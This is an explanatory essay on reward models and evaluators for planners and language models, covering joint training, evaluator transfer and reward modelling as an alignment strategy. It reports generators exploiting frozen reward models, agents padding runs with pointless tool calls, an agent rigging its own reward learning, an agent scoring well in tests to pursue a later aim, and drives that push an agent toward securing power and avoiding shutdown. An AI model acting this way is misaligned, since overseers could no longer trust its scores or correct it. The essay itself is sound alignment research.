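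People can label plans before or after the robot carries them out. Labelling them beforehand, based on imagined outcomes, avoids real damage, but the label is wrong if the world model failed to predict the damage. BOOM follows a similar cycle of planning, acting and retraining, but a simulator, rather than a person, supplies the reward after each executed action.

The reward model's gradients don't need to reach the encoder in this loop. But if the encoder keeps training for other reasons, the reward model has to be trained with it or refitted before the next search.

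### When a more accurate world model plans worse

Joint training is also meant to solve a problem between the world model and the planner, which can arise even if the reward model is perfect. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem as optimising one objective in the hope that another will also improve. Engineers usually train a world model to predict the next state accurately, but they want it to produce good plans. A warehouse model that predicts most things precisely but misses a collision can lead to worse plans than a cruder model that predicts the collision.

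Lambert and colleagues compared prediction accuracy with reward for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated cheetah. Models that predicted successful behaviour more accurately tended to yield more reward, though with many exceptions. They found no clear trend when they measured accuracy across the whole range of states.

They also deliberately altered one cart-and-pole model. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without making the model's predictions less accurate on test data. The average reward fell from 176 to 98, while the prediction score improved slightly. The altered model's planned actions looked much like the original's except at one moment. A good prediction score therefore doesn't guarantee good plans. However, ordinary training doesn't search for harmful changes, so the experiment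 doesn't measure how often they occur.

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave training examples more weight the closer they were to an expert's path. The agent then learned the cart task from less data. But training only on examples very close to that path made planning worse, because the planner also needs predictions for small deviations. The method also requires a good path in advance, which the planner is usually supposed to find.

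### Training the world model for its use

Decision-aware methods train the world model with information about rewards, values or the policy. Value equivalence is the theoretical justification for this. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys these methods and concludes that the best way to learn a model remains unresolved.

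*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the world model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected return (the total discounted reward). An additional network, the classifier, learns to distinguish real transitions from those the model generates. The model and the policy both learn to produce high rewards through transitions that the classifier rates as realistic.

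The resulting model is deliberately optimistic. Each possible course of events gets a probability proportional to its true probability times its return. Suppose a plan leads to a return of 9 or 1 with equal probability. The optimistic model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so it predicts an average of 8.2 instead of 5. The classifier corrects for this by adding $\log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the true probability and $q$ the model's. In this one-step case, the corrected scores are

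$$\log 9 + \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} = \log 5, \qquad \log 1 + \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} = \log 5$$

Both equal the logarithm of the true average, so the optimism is harmless only when the correction is used with it. If an engineer attached a new reward model to this world model without the classifier, the predictions would favour outcomes that scored highly under the old reward.

In robot control tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues had to remove the correction from the policy's reward because it discouraged exploration. The practical version therefore lacks the theoretical guarantee. It performed about as well as MBPO, a standard method that trains its model separately, on three locomotion tasks and outperformed it on all four tasks in a robot manipulation benchmark. In one visualised task, the learned model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot arm before the arm touched it. Such a prediction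 may help the agent learn to grasp, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether the robot had damaged something.

*λ-AC* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) tested two losses, MuZero's and IterVAML, that compare the values of predicted and real states. The baseline only predicted the next latent state. On three simulated running tasks, the value-based losses clearly helped only with the hardest body, a humanoid. MuZero's loss also helped when the networks were small, which fits Grimm and colleagues' result for networks too small to represent everything. Training with IterVAML failed without the baseline's latent prediction loss to stabilise it, so information about values supplemented general prediction rather than replacing it.

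BOOM made much larger gains by addressing a different mismatch, between the actions the planner takes and those the policy would take. In agents like TD-MPC2, the successor to TD-MPC, the planner collects the data, while the value function estimates the policy's future rewards. If the policy would take actions that the planner seldom takes, the value function has little data about them and tends to overestimate their value. BOOM therefore trains the policy to imitate the planner's recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. The table gives average returns over three training runs.

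| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 | BMPC (policy only imitates the planner) | BOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven humanoid and dog tasks | 745.6 | 835.8 | 877.7 |
| Seven tasks with a humanoid robot | 338.8 | 511.7 | 820.6 |

TD-MPC2 and BOOM both train the encoder, world model, reward model and value function together. BOOM's improvement over TD-MPC2 is therefore evidence that matching the policy to the data helps, but it is not evidence that sending reward gradients into the encoder does.

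### Rewards for observed and imagined states

A reward model can also fail because the planner gives it a different kind of state than it was trained on. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in DWELL, an agent built on a pretrained vision-language network. DWELL computes one latent state from a new observation and predicts another without seeing that observation. Prediction errors accumulate, so the predicted states drift further from the observed ones as the horizon grows.

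Suppose the warehouse world model predicts only half of the damage several steps ahead. For plan B, the observed state would have $d = 1$, but the imagined state has $d = 0.5$. A reward model trained on observed states would then compute $0.5 - 5 \times 0.5 = -2$ instead of $-4.5$. If it were trained on imagined states paired with real rewards, it would learn $p - 10d$ and compute $-4.5$.

Li and colleagues train DWELL's reward model in this second way. They start from an observed state, roll the world model forward through recorded actions for a random number of steps, and fit the predicted reward to the reward the environment gave. The method requires recorded outcomes, so it can't label an untried plan. They didn't test this choice separately, so DWELL's results don't show how much it helped.

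The repair also makes the reward model depend on the world model's mistakes. If the world model improved and predicted $d = 1$, the rule $p - 10d$ would score plan B at −9.5. A reward model trained on imagined states therefore needs refitting when the predictor changes, even if the encoder stays the same.

DWELL also provides some evidence that a shared latent format helps. In one variant, Li and colleagues gave the policy its own latent space and trained an adapter to convert predicted states into it. Success fell from 53% to 38% in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 51% to 42% in a small grid game and from 39% to 31% in navigation. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the adapter's results in Sokoban and the grid game varied widely. The adapter converted states for the policy, not for a reward model, but a separate reward model would need a similar conversion.

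### Where losses on latent states go wrong

Joint training doesn't guarantee a correct model, because the combined loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the correct one. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives several counterexamples.

One problem is that the encoder determines what the world model has to predict. Suppose the current reward ignores damage, and a fast turn knocks over boxes at random, half the time. An encoder that records the boxes leaves an unavoidable prediction loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on this event, while one that ignores them has a loss of 0. Minimizing the loss therefore favours an encoder that drops the information a later reward that depends on damage would need. A high loss can mean that the model predicts badly or that the encoder tracks something random, and Jiang points out that the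 loss alone can't distinguish these cases.

Predicting rewards instead gives all models the same target, but a version of MuZero's loss fails in another way. In a warehouse version of Jiang's example, a coin flip decides whether the left or the right aisle is free. The robot can see which aisle is free before it chooses, and gets a reward of 1 for choosing that aisle and 0 otherwise. In the training data, the robot chooses at random.

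The true model simulates its own coin flip, which matches the recorded one half the time. Its predicted reward is wrong by 1 in the other half, so its average squared error is $1/2$. A false model predicts a fictional situation in which either aisle earns $1/2$. It is always wrong by $1/2$, so its squared error is $1/4$. Training would favor the false model, even though it predicts a reward of $1/2$ for a robot that looks before choosing, which really earns 1. If another route reliably earned 0.7, an agent that trusted this model would take that route.

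Voelcker and colleagues prove that MuZero's joint training of model and value function can fail to learn the true model and values in environments with randomness, even when the networks can represent both. They tested this by adding noise to the humanoid's actions. At the highest noise level, the agent using MuZero's loss did no better than the one without information about values, while the performance of the agent using IterVAML fell less.

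Environments without chance events can also cause trouble. In Jiang's last example, a true and a false model predict the same reward for every sequence of left and right turns except the one with only right turns, where the false model predicts 100 and the true reward is 0. A random sequence of $H$ turns matches it with probability $(1/2)^H$, or about one in a million for 20 turns. A planner searching the false model for the highest reward would pick this sequence. Trying it once would expose the error, so data collected by the planner can fix a problem that shared gradients don't.

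### What the parts lose by training together

The clearest drawback of joint training is a narrower world model. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that fitting a world model closely to the agent's current behaviour is often acceptable for a single task but becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. A new reward has a similar effect because it calls for new behaviour. This drawback isn't inevitable. Eysenbach and colleagues found that, in a small grid world, their optimistic model didn't slow learning on dissimilar tasks and could speed it up on difficult similar ones. But a grid world doesn't force a network to discard information the way a camera image might.

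Joint training also removes an independent check. Suppose the encoder loses all trace of damage in 10% of damaging plans. A reward model and a second evaluator that both use its latent states will miss the damage in all of those plans. If the second evaluator used camera images and independently missed 10%, both would miss only 1%. Sharing data weakens the check too, because a low error on plans the reward model has trained on is weak evidence of a low error on new plans. Engineers can measure the error on new plans by keeping some labelled plans out of training, but they have to keep collecting more as the planner changes.

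Finally, errors in one part can hide errors in another. The rule $p - 10d$ gave plan B the right score only because the world model underestimated the damage. Checking the final score would not have revealed either error.

### When the agent can influence its reward model

Once the planner's actions determine the labels, they also affect what the reward model learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that tries to maximise whatever reward function it will have learned by the end. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it expects to learn. In an *unriggable* process, the average

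$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so whatever has happened so far. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability that the agent ends up with the reward function $R$ after that history.

Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker gives a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor gives 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, so it asks its mother. It would still do so if asking her reduced its reward by 1 under either goal, since $10 - 1$ is more than 1. The child would then be giving up reward by both standards to get the goal that is easier to satisfy.

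A stronger condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can reveal but not change. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals the answer. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the child gets the same answer on average from either parent. It is still influenceable, because whenever the parents would disagree, the child's choice of which one to ask determines its goal.

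Armstrong and colleagues simulated this in a small grid where each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and the father stands closer than the mother. They compared the standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose goal is set by what the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asks her. The table gives the average reward, judged by the mother's answer, for the best behaviour each agent learned.

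| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5, after a pointless visit to the mother | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1, avoids asking and takes the banker's money | 0.9 |
| Independent coin flips | 2.45, asks the father because he is closer | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer, by coin flip | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the standard agent knows what answer it would get if it asked. As long as it doesn't ask, it counts each goal as half right, so taking the money seems better than learning that it should be a doctor.

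A warehouse robot with a strict supervisor by day and a lenient one at night could save doubtful deliveries for the night shift if it planned for its future reward function. Most of the planners discussed so far score plans with their current reward model, so they lack this incentive. Their choices still determine which outcomes people label, and a planner that predicts its own retraining could have other reasons to interfere with that retraining.

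One partial remedy, based on the counterfactual method, is to take the decisive labels from plans and supervisors that the robot can't select, though this gives up some of the benefit of labelling the planner's own proposals. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and that making one uninfluenceable requires people to settle much of the specification in advance. But in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, continued human correction kept exploits in check. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk that the robot will influence the learning process against the risk of errors they can no longer correct.

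### Between separate and joint training

The simplest compromise between separate and joint training is to freeze the encoder and world model but keep refitting the reward model to labels on the planner's proposals. Another is to let the world model keep learning from new experience but block gradients from the reward from updating it.

| Arrangement | Information missing from the latent state | Overrated plans | Reuse with another reward |
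|---|---|---|---|
| All parts frozen | Stays missing | Remain | Limited by what the world model learned |
| World model frozen, reward model refitted | Stays missing | Corrected if labels generalise | Same world model, new labels |
| World model learns without reward gradients, reward model refitted | Added only if prediction requires it | Corrected if labels generalise | Usually broad, but the reward model must keep up |
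| Full joint training | Added if the current reward requires it | Corrected if labels generalise | Often narrow |

Li and colleagues tested DWELL with a frozen world model. In Sokoban and the grid game, it kept pace with the full version early in training but soon stopped improving, while the full version continued to improve. This was probably because the improving policy reached states that were rare in the world model's training data. In a set of household tasks, however, DWELL used a frozen world model throughout policy training and still had the highest success rate of the trained agents, 18% against 13% for the next best. DWELL also learned from scripted demonstrations in those tasks, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

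Another compromise is to let reward gradients update the encoder but train on progress and damage as separate targets, so designers can reweight them later.

Engineers can test which kind of sharing an agent needs by refitting the reward model on frozen latent states. If a large network can't fit even its training labels, as with plans B and C, either the labels are inconsistent or the latent state lacks information. Asking several people to label the same outcomes helps distinguish these causes, and the encoder needs to change only if information is missing. If the reward model fits its training labels but fails on the planner's new proposals, the engineers should label more of those proposals first.

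## Does plain text make a separate evaluator easier to attach to a language model?

Language models seem to avoid incompatible latent formats because they write their reasoning and proposed actions in words. One company's evaluator can therefore score the output of another company's model without converting it.

### Searching over text

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, describe step-by-step reasoning in much the same terms as planning. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next piece of text, and the next state is the two joined together:

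$$s_{t+1} = [s_t, a_t]$$

As in model-based planning, a wider search is more likely to find a candidate that the evaluator overrates. But joining two texts is always exact, so the search needs no learned world model. Exact joining is enough for a mathematical solution, which consists entirely of text. If a language model directs the warehouse robot, however, adding "take the short aisle" to the plan doesn't show whether the boxes will fall. The language model has to write a prediction, the evaluator has to make one, or the robot has to act and report what happened. A wrong prediction in words misleads the evaluator as much as a wrong rollout would.

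The two main kinds of text evaluator are the *outcome reward model*, which gives a single score to a finished response, and the *process reward model*, which scores each step. The simplest search is best-of-N, in which the generator (the language model that proposes solutions) writes N complete responses and the evaluator picks one. Beam search uses a process reward model before the responses are finished. The generator might write 16 possible first steps, of which the evaluator keeps the best four, and then write four continuations of each, making 16 again. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that search guided by a process reward model could nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation.

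Engineers also have to decide how to combine the step scores. Suppose solution A scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 on its three steps, and solution B scores 0.7 on each. A ranks higher if they use the average or the last step's score, but B ranks higher if they use the lowest score.

A process reward model often resembles a value function more than a reward function. One common way to label a step is to have a language model finish the solution several times and count how often it gets the right answer. If a weak generator succeeds from a given step two times out of ten and a strong one nine times, the correct score for that step is 0.2 for the weak generator and 0.9 for the strong one. Replacing the generator therefore makes the evaluator out of date, even though its input format is the same. People can instead label whether each step is correct, which depends less on which model finishes the solution.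 However, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* that correctness is ambiguous too, since a wrong step can help by ruling out a dead end.

### Transfer between generators

Liu and colleagues tested seven process reward models with generators from two families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on competition mathematics. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen evaluators improved with more computation. Searches guided by the other three evaluators, Math-Shepherd and two RLHFlow models, did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common answer without an evaluator. Results were similar with a Qwen generator of about the same size.

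Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models generalise poorly across generators and tasks. Their results support a weaker claim, because some evaluators did transfer. The Qwen evaluators were trained on solutions by Qwen models and still worked with Llama, but both RLHFlow evaluators were built from the same Llama model that they failed to guide. The quality of an evaluator's training data may therefore matter as much as its match with the generator. None of the seven evaluators was trained on solutions from the generators tested, so the experiment doesn't show how much better a matched evaluator would have done.

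The two RLHFlow evaluators show more clearly what an evaluator can pick up from another generator. They share a base model but were trained on solutions from different generators, which averaged 237 tokens (words or parts of words) for the first evaluator and 333 for the second. With the same generator and budget, searches using the second evaluator used nearly twice as many tokens. In one problem that Liu and colleagues examined, the first evaluator gave high scores to short responses and the search ended in a wrong answer, while the search with the second reached a correct one. A preference for a certain length does little harm on the solutions an evaluator was trained on, but it can determine the search's answer when another generator writes longer or shorter solutions.

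Poor evaluators did more damage when they chose every step than when they ranked complete solutions. With Math-Shepherd and the RLHFlow models, best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search, probably because one bad early choice discards every solution the rejected steps could have led to. Relying on a single response's score can also lower accuracy. With one Skywork evaluator, picking the response with the highest final-step score gave 84.4% correct answers, while adding up the scores of responses that shared an answer and picking the answer with the highest total gave 87.0%.

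*MASPRM* (2025) reports a more successful transfer. Its process reward model was trained on runs by agents built on a small Qwen model, then used unchanged to guide agents built on a Llama model. Search with this evaluator was 8.7 to 13.0 percentage points more accurate than search guided only by the generator's own probabilities. Unlike the stitched driving agents, the evaluator and the Llama agents needed no conversion between them. The comparison doesn't show how much an evaluator trained on the Llama agents' own runs would have helped.

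This evaluator did worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in *MASPRM*'s tests on two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and MATH), one general knowledge dataset (MMLU) and one logic dataset (LogiQA).

| Test dataset | No learned evaluator | Evaluator trained on a related dataset | Evaluator trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 73.6 (MATH) | 82.9 |
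| MATH | 42.5 | 47.9 (GSM8K) | 51.8 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 69.1 (LogiQA) | 75.2 |
| LogiQA | 36.5 | 41.8 (MMLU) | 45.5 |

In each row, the evaluator from the related dataset achieved between 54% and 59% of the possible gain.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tests whether an evaluator transfers to new generators and, separately, to new benchmarks. It trains the evaluator to predict whether an agent's run will succeed, and measures how often a successful run scores higher than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. For new generators, this figure was 0.795 after training on one other generator's runs and 0.835 after training on two, against about 0.86 for familiar generators. All the generators attempted the same tasks, so the improvement came from their variety. On new benchmarks, however, the evaluator did no better than a version without this training, however many benchmarks it had learned from. Collecting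 runs from several generators appears to provide much of what an evaluator needs to be reusable, but designers also need examples from the tasks it will judge.

### Judging whole plans

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on agents that use software tools. The quality of such an agent's plan is harder to define than the correctness of a mathematical answer that a program can check. The paper's benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Both trajectories in a pair come from agents given the same task and tools, and the evaluator has to identify the better one.

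The pairs belong to four families:

- *Safety refusal* tests whether the agent declines a harmful request clearly and early enough.
- *Tool irrelevance or unavailability* covers tasks for which the available tools don't help, so the agent should answer directly or admit what it can't do.
- *Complex planning* requires several dependent steps, sometimes with a change of instructions halfway.
- *Robust error recovery* includes failed tool calls that the agent has to diagnose and work around.

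Wang and colleagues made the worse trajectories, the distractors, hard to recognise by length or style. Many contain real mistakes that various language models made on the same tasks. Others contain a fault inserted by rule, such as a dropped constraint or a failed call repeated without changes. For a third group, a language model slightly changed the text of a good trajectory but left the recorded tool calls and results alone. In a warehouse, this would be like attaching a report of a clean delivery to a log that shows a fallen stack of boxes.

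They tested 21 evaluators. The table gives the range of accuracy within each kind, where guessing would give 50%.

| Kind of evaluator | Average over all tests | Hard planning with several user turns | Safety refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that score each trajectory alone | 52.8–69.2% | 49.1–66.2% | 49.0–58.5% |
| Reward models that compare two trajectories in writing | 65.0–66.5% | 58.8–62.1% | 56.6–62.4% |
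| General language models used as judges | 50.7–70.0% | 36.2–68.8% | 40.7–84.8% |

No evaluator did well on every task. GPT-5 was the most accurate on safety refusal, at 84.8%, but got only 45.8% on the hardest planning pairs. Stronger models have since replaced several of these judges, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what current evaluators can do. Still, accuracy varied enough between tasks that an average score is a weak basis for choosing an evaluator.

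Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. General language models declined most steeply, probably because they had to process both trajectories at once. The longest single trajectory has about 30,000 tokens including its context, so lengths above 32,000 probably count both trajectories in a pair, and there can't be many inputs that long.

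Some errors were systematic enough for a planner to exploit. Evaluators often gave higher scores to agents that called irrelevant tools, so an agent could raise its score with pointless calls. Evaluators also tended to reward any retry after an error, even an identical one, and to give higher scores for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. For example, a warehouse robot could get a high score for delivering a parcel to the old address.

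The benchmark's labels also have limits. A panel of three language models scored most trajectories, and people checked only 291 pairs. Two annotators agreed well with each other on those pairs, but their agreement doesn't measure how well people agree with the panel.

### Training the generator and evaluator together

If an evaluator fails on unfamiliar solutions, engineers can keep training it on what the generator currently writes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach most directly with a fixed evaluator. Its reward model scores each mathematical solution by comparing it with a reference answer, and the generator learns only from those scores. After each round, a rule-based checker finds a correct solution among the generator's attempts, and a language model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered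 version.

With the reward model fixed, a small Qwen generator's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 54.9% before training to 38.9%. Its scores during training rose nearly to the maximum, so it had learned to exploit the reward model. Cooper, which kept updating the reward model, reached 58.0%, only half a point above the 57.5% from training on the rule-based checker alone. Results for a Llama generator were similar, with 24.8% for the fixed reward model, 42.7% for Cooper and 42.2% for the rules.

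The reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed close to 89.7% throughout the updates. The updates apparently corrected errors that the generator could find but the test didn't cover. This supports the argument in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that engineers should evaluate a process reward model by its effect on the generator it trains.

*RL Tango* (2025) trains an evaluator that writes a judgement of every step. The evaluator earns a reward when its final verdict on a solution matches a rule-based check of the answer, and it updates once for every three generator updates. The generator learns from the same check and from the evaluator's step scores. The weight on these scores shrinks during training to limit exploitation. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% when the generator was trained on the check alone.

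That comparison doesn't involve a frozen evaluator. Tango tested one only with much smaller models on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words. The generator ended up less accurate with the frozen evaluator than with none, and joint training did best. But the frozen evaluator was inaccurate from the start, so the result shows that training the evaluator helps, not that it helps to train it alongside the generator. When the generator was frozen instead, the evaluator soon stopped improving because it had no new kinds of solution to learn from.

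PRIME, the system by Cui and colleagues, starts the generator and evaluator as copies of one language model. The evaluator's reward for the next token $y_t$, given the text before it, is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the token, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor, set to 0.05. A token's reward is about 0.035 if the evaluator assigns it twice the probability that the original model does, and about −0.035 if it assigns half. Training uses labels for final answers to adjust the evaluator so that the rewards for all the tokens in a solution add up to a high total if the solution is correct and a low total if it is wrong.

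*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which describes this kind of evaluator, found that adding labels for individual steps didn't improve it further. Being good at picking good solutions also didn't make these evaluators good at writing them, even though each one is a language model that can be used for both.

PRIME reached an average of 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the same amount of training on final answers alone. Cui and colleagues also found that an evaluator that began as a copy of the generator and kept learning did better than one trained separately beforehand, whether or not the separately trained one kept learning.

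| System | Data for updating the evaluator | Compared with a fixed evaluator | Compared with checking answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | The generator's correct solutions and altered, wrong versions | 58.0% against 38.9% | 58.0% against 57.5% |
| Tango | The generator's new solutions, with their answers checked | Better, but tested only on a toy task | 46.1% against 37.0% |
| PRIME | The generator's new solutions, with their answers checked | Better than a separately trained one | 41.0% against 36.9% |

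In all three systems, the generator and evaluator keep separate weights during training, and the evaluator's errors don't adjust the generator's internal representations. The gains therefore come from fresh data and regular updates, and in PRIME possibly also from starting with the same weights. Engineers could therefore keep an evaluator as a separate component as long as they continued to train it.

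The evaluator may still become tied to its generator. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends PRIME's idea to agents and scores each action by how much more likely it is under the evaluator than under a recent version of the agent, so the score is meaningful only relative to that version. All three systems in the table also depend on an automatic check of final answers. In a preliminary test, Cooper's checker missed 37% of correct solutions, but 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, which made it a reliable source of positive examples. There is no comparable check for whether the time saved was worth a damaged parcel.

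### Reasoning in latent vectors

A language model and a text evaluator no longer share a format if the model stops writing out its reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes models that feed their internal states back as input for several steps before they write an answer. These states, called latent thoughts, are vectors like a planner's latent states, so an evaluator built for text can't process them.

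One solution is to train a reward model on the vectors. Du, Dong and Ning (2025) did this in *Latent Thinking Optimization* for Huginn-3.5B, a model that starts from random noise and refines it over 32 steps before producing an answer. They sampled five chains of latent thoughts for each training problem and trained a small classifier to predict which ones led to correct answers. A correct chain scored higher than an incorrect one almost every time in school arithmetic and about 80% of the time in Python programming.

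Du and colleagues then used the classifier as a reward model to select among chains that Huginn had generated. They report that it generalises well across subjects, whereas transfer between benchmarks was poor in *Divergent Paths*. But the classifier learned the format of one model's vectors, so attaching it to a model with another format would recreate the mismatch between encoders and controllers. Selecting among sampled chains also keeps the search near the classifier's training data. A search that altered the vectors directly to raise the score could more easily find vectors that the classifier wrongly scores highly.

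*Latent Reward Steering* (2026) trains a similar small network and labels every position in a chain by whether the final answer was correct. A sound first step in a failed solution is therefore labeled a failure. Over many examples, the network can still learn how often chains that begin a certain way succeed, but that rate again depends on how well the model usually continues.

Engineers could instead translate the latent thoughts into words and use an ordinary evaluator. According to *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026), decoding intermediate states for an external grader adds significant computation and makes the system harder to build. The translation could also leave out or misstate part of the reasoning, as with the translators for the warehouse robot's hidden damage.

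*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) scores latent thoughts without interpreting the vectors. During training, the model writes several answers from the same thought, and their average reward becomes the thought's score. If three of four answers are correct, the thought scores 0.75. The evaluator only needs to process finished answers, so engineers can replace it without knowing the latent format. The drawbacks are that the model has to write several answers for every thought, and that faulty reasoning still gets a high score if it leads to acceptable answers.

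## Is a separate evaluator a good way to align a capable planner?

Researchers call an agent aligned if it behaves as its users intend. A reward model like the warehouse robot's is meant to achieve this on a small scale. The planner may be far better than its designers at finding routes, but it should still avoid breaking things because breakage lowers the score. Researchers still disagree about whether this would also work for a planner much more capable than its supervisors, and there are few relevant experiments.

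### Separating what from how

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes that a reward model learn what to achieve while an agent learns how to achieve it. For example, a supervisor who can't steer a robot can still tell whether it delivered a parcel intact, and the agent has to work out which of its movements led to that result. Supervisors only need to judge a sample of outcomes, and engineers can later attach a more capable agent to the same reward model.

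The agenda assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. An analogy from computing supports the second assumption. A robot that must visit 20 shelves and return to the first has about 60 million billion possible round trips, but checking that a proposed trip visits every shelf takes only 20 steps.

That check is easy because the requirement is exact and complete, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways a delivery can go wrong. According to the agenda, the assumption can also fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be as hard as giving one. "Is this plan safe?" is such a question. Asking for an explanation helps, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

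Separation also lets engineers test the reward model without relying on the agent. In Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, the learned reward matched the game's own score well in Hero and poorly in Breakout, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. New agents did much worse against a frozen reward model in three games, Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, but not in Breakout. Comparing the learned reward with the score would therefore have warned engineers about Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge but wrongly reassured them about Hero.

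### Three ways to end up with broken boxes

Suppose the warehouse robot can either carry out plan B, which knocks over boxes, or stand still for a reward of 0. It should stand still, but three faults could lead it to choose plan B.

| Fault | Evaluator's rule | Damage the evaluator detects | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator has the wrong standard | $p$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| The evaluator misreads the plan | $p - 5d$ | 0 | 0.5 |
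| The planner doesn't maximise the score | $p - 5d$ | 1 | −4.5 |

A separate evaluator helps most in detecting a planner that doesn't maximise the score. Engineers can record the scores of the chosen plan and its alternatives, and a robot that picks a plan scored −4.5 over one scored 0 is clearly not following its evaluator. They can't make this check on an agent that consists of a single policy network, because it has no separate evaluator scores to record.

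A separate evaluator also makes a wrong standard easier to detect. Engineers can give the evaluator an accurate description of an accident and compare its score with people's judgements, without running the planner. This only reveals mistakes in cases that people think to test and can judge.

Separating the evaluator from the planner helps least when the evaluator misreads a plan. To notice that the evaluator missed the damage a plan would cause, engineers need independent evidence of what the plan would do. Separation can even cause misreadings, through errors in translating the planner's latent states.

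*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the term *reward-result gap* for the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to maximise. A gap may arise because training stalled or the agent explored too little, so it doesn't prove that the agent has a competing goal. The absence of a gap doesn't rule out a competing goal either, because an agent could score well during tests as a means to some later aim and behave differently once the tests end.

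The agenda also suggests splitting the agent into a plan generator, which writes a plan that people can read and approve, and an executor, which carries it out. This gives people a chance to catch both wrong standards and misreadings, provided the written plan mentions everything that matters.

### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed a planning architecture in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes and criticises the paper's passages on motivation.

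1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. The world model predicts what would follow from possible actions.
3. The *intrinsic cost* module assigns each current or predicted state a number that represents the agent's discomfort.
4. The *trainable critic* estimates the intrinsic cost still to come.
5. The agent searches for actions that keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run.

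The intrinsic cost is a reward function with its sign reversed, and the critic is a value function. The critic learns from experience, but engineers build in the intrinsic cost and keep it fixed. LeCun considers this necessary to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. However, another module, the configurator, may adjust the cost to produce different behaviour at different times, so a fixed cost module doesn't guarantee a fixed objective.

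LeCun suggests several components for the cost. A robot might have equivalents of pain and hunger: excessive force on its joints could register as pain, and a low battery as hunger. Curiosity would lead it into varied situations that help train its world model. Social drives would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant.

Byrnes objects that some of these drives work against human control. An agent with a built-in aversion to a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity wouldn't solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a goal like designing a better solar cell gives it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

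The social drives are meant to counteract this, but LeCun's paper describes them only in a few phrases. Byrnes therefore works out one possible version. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is it in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising it?
- Is a human in pain?

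A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting negatively. Engineers then freeze this network and add it to the intrinsic cost.

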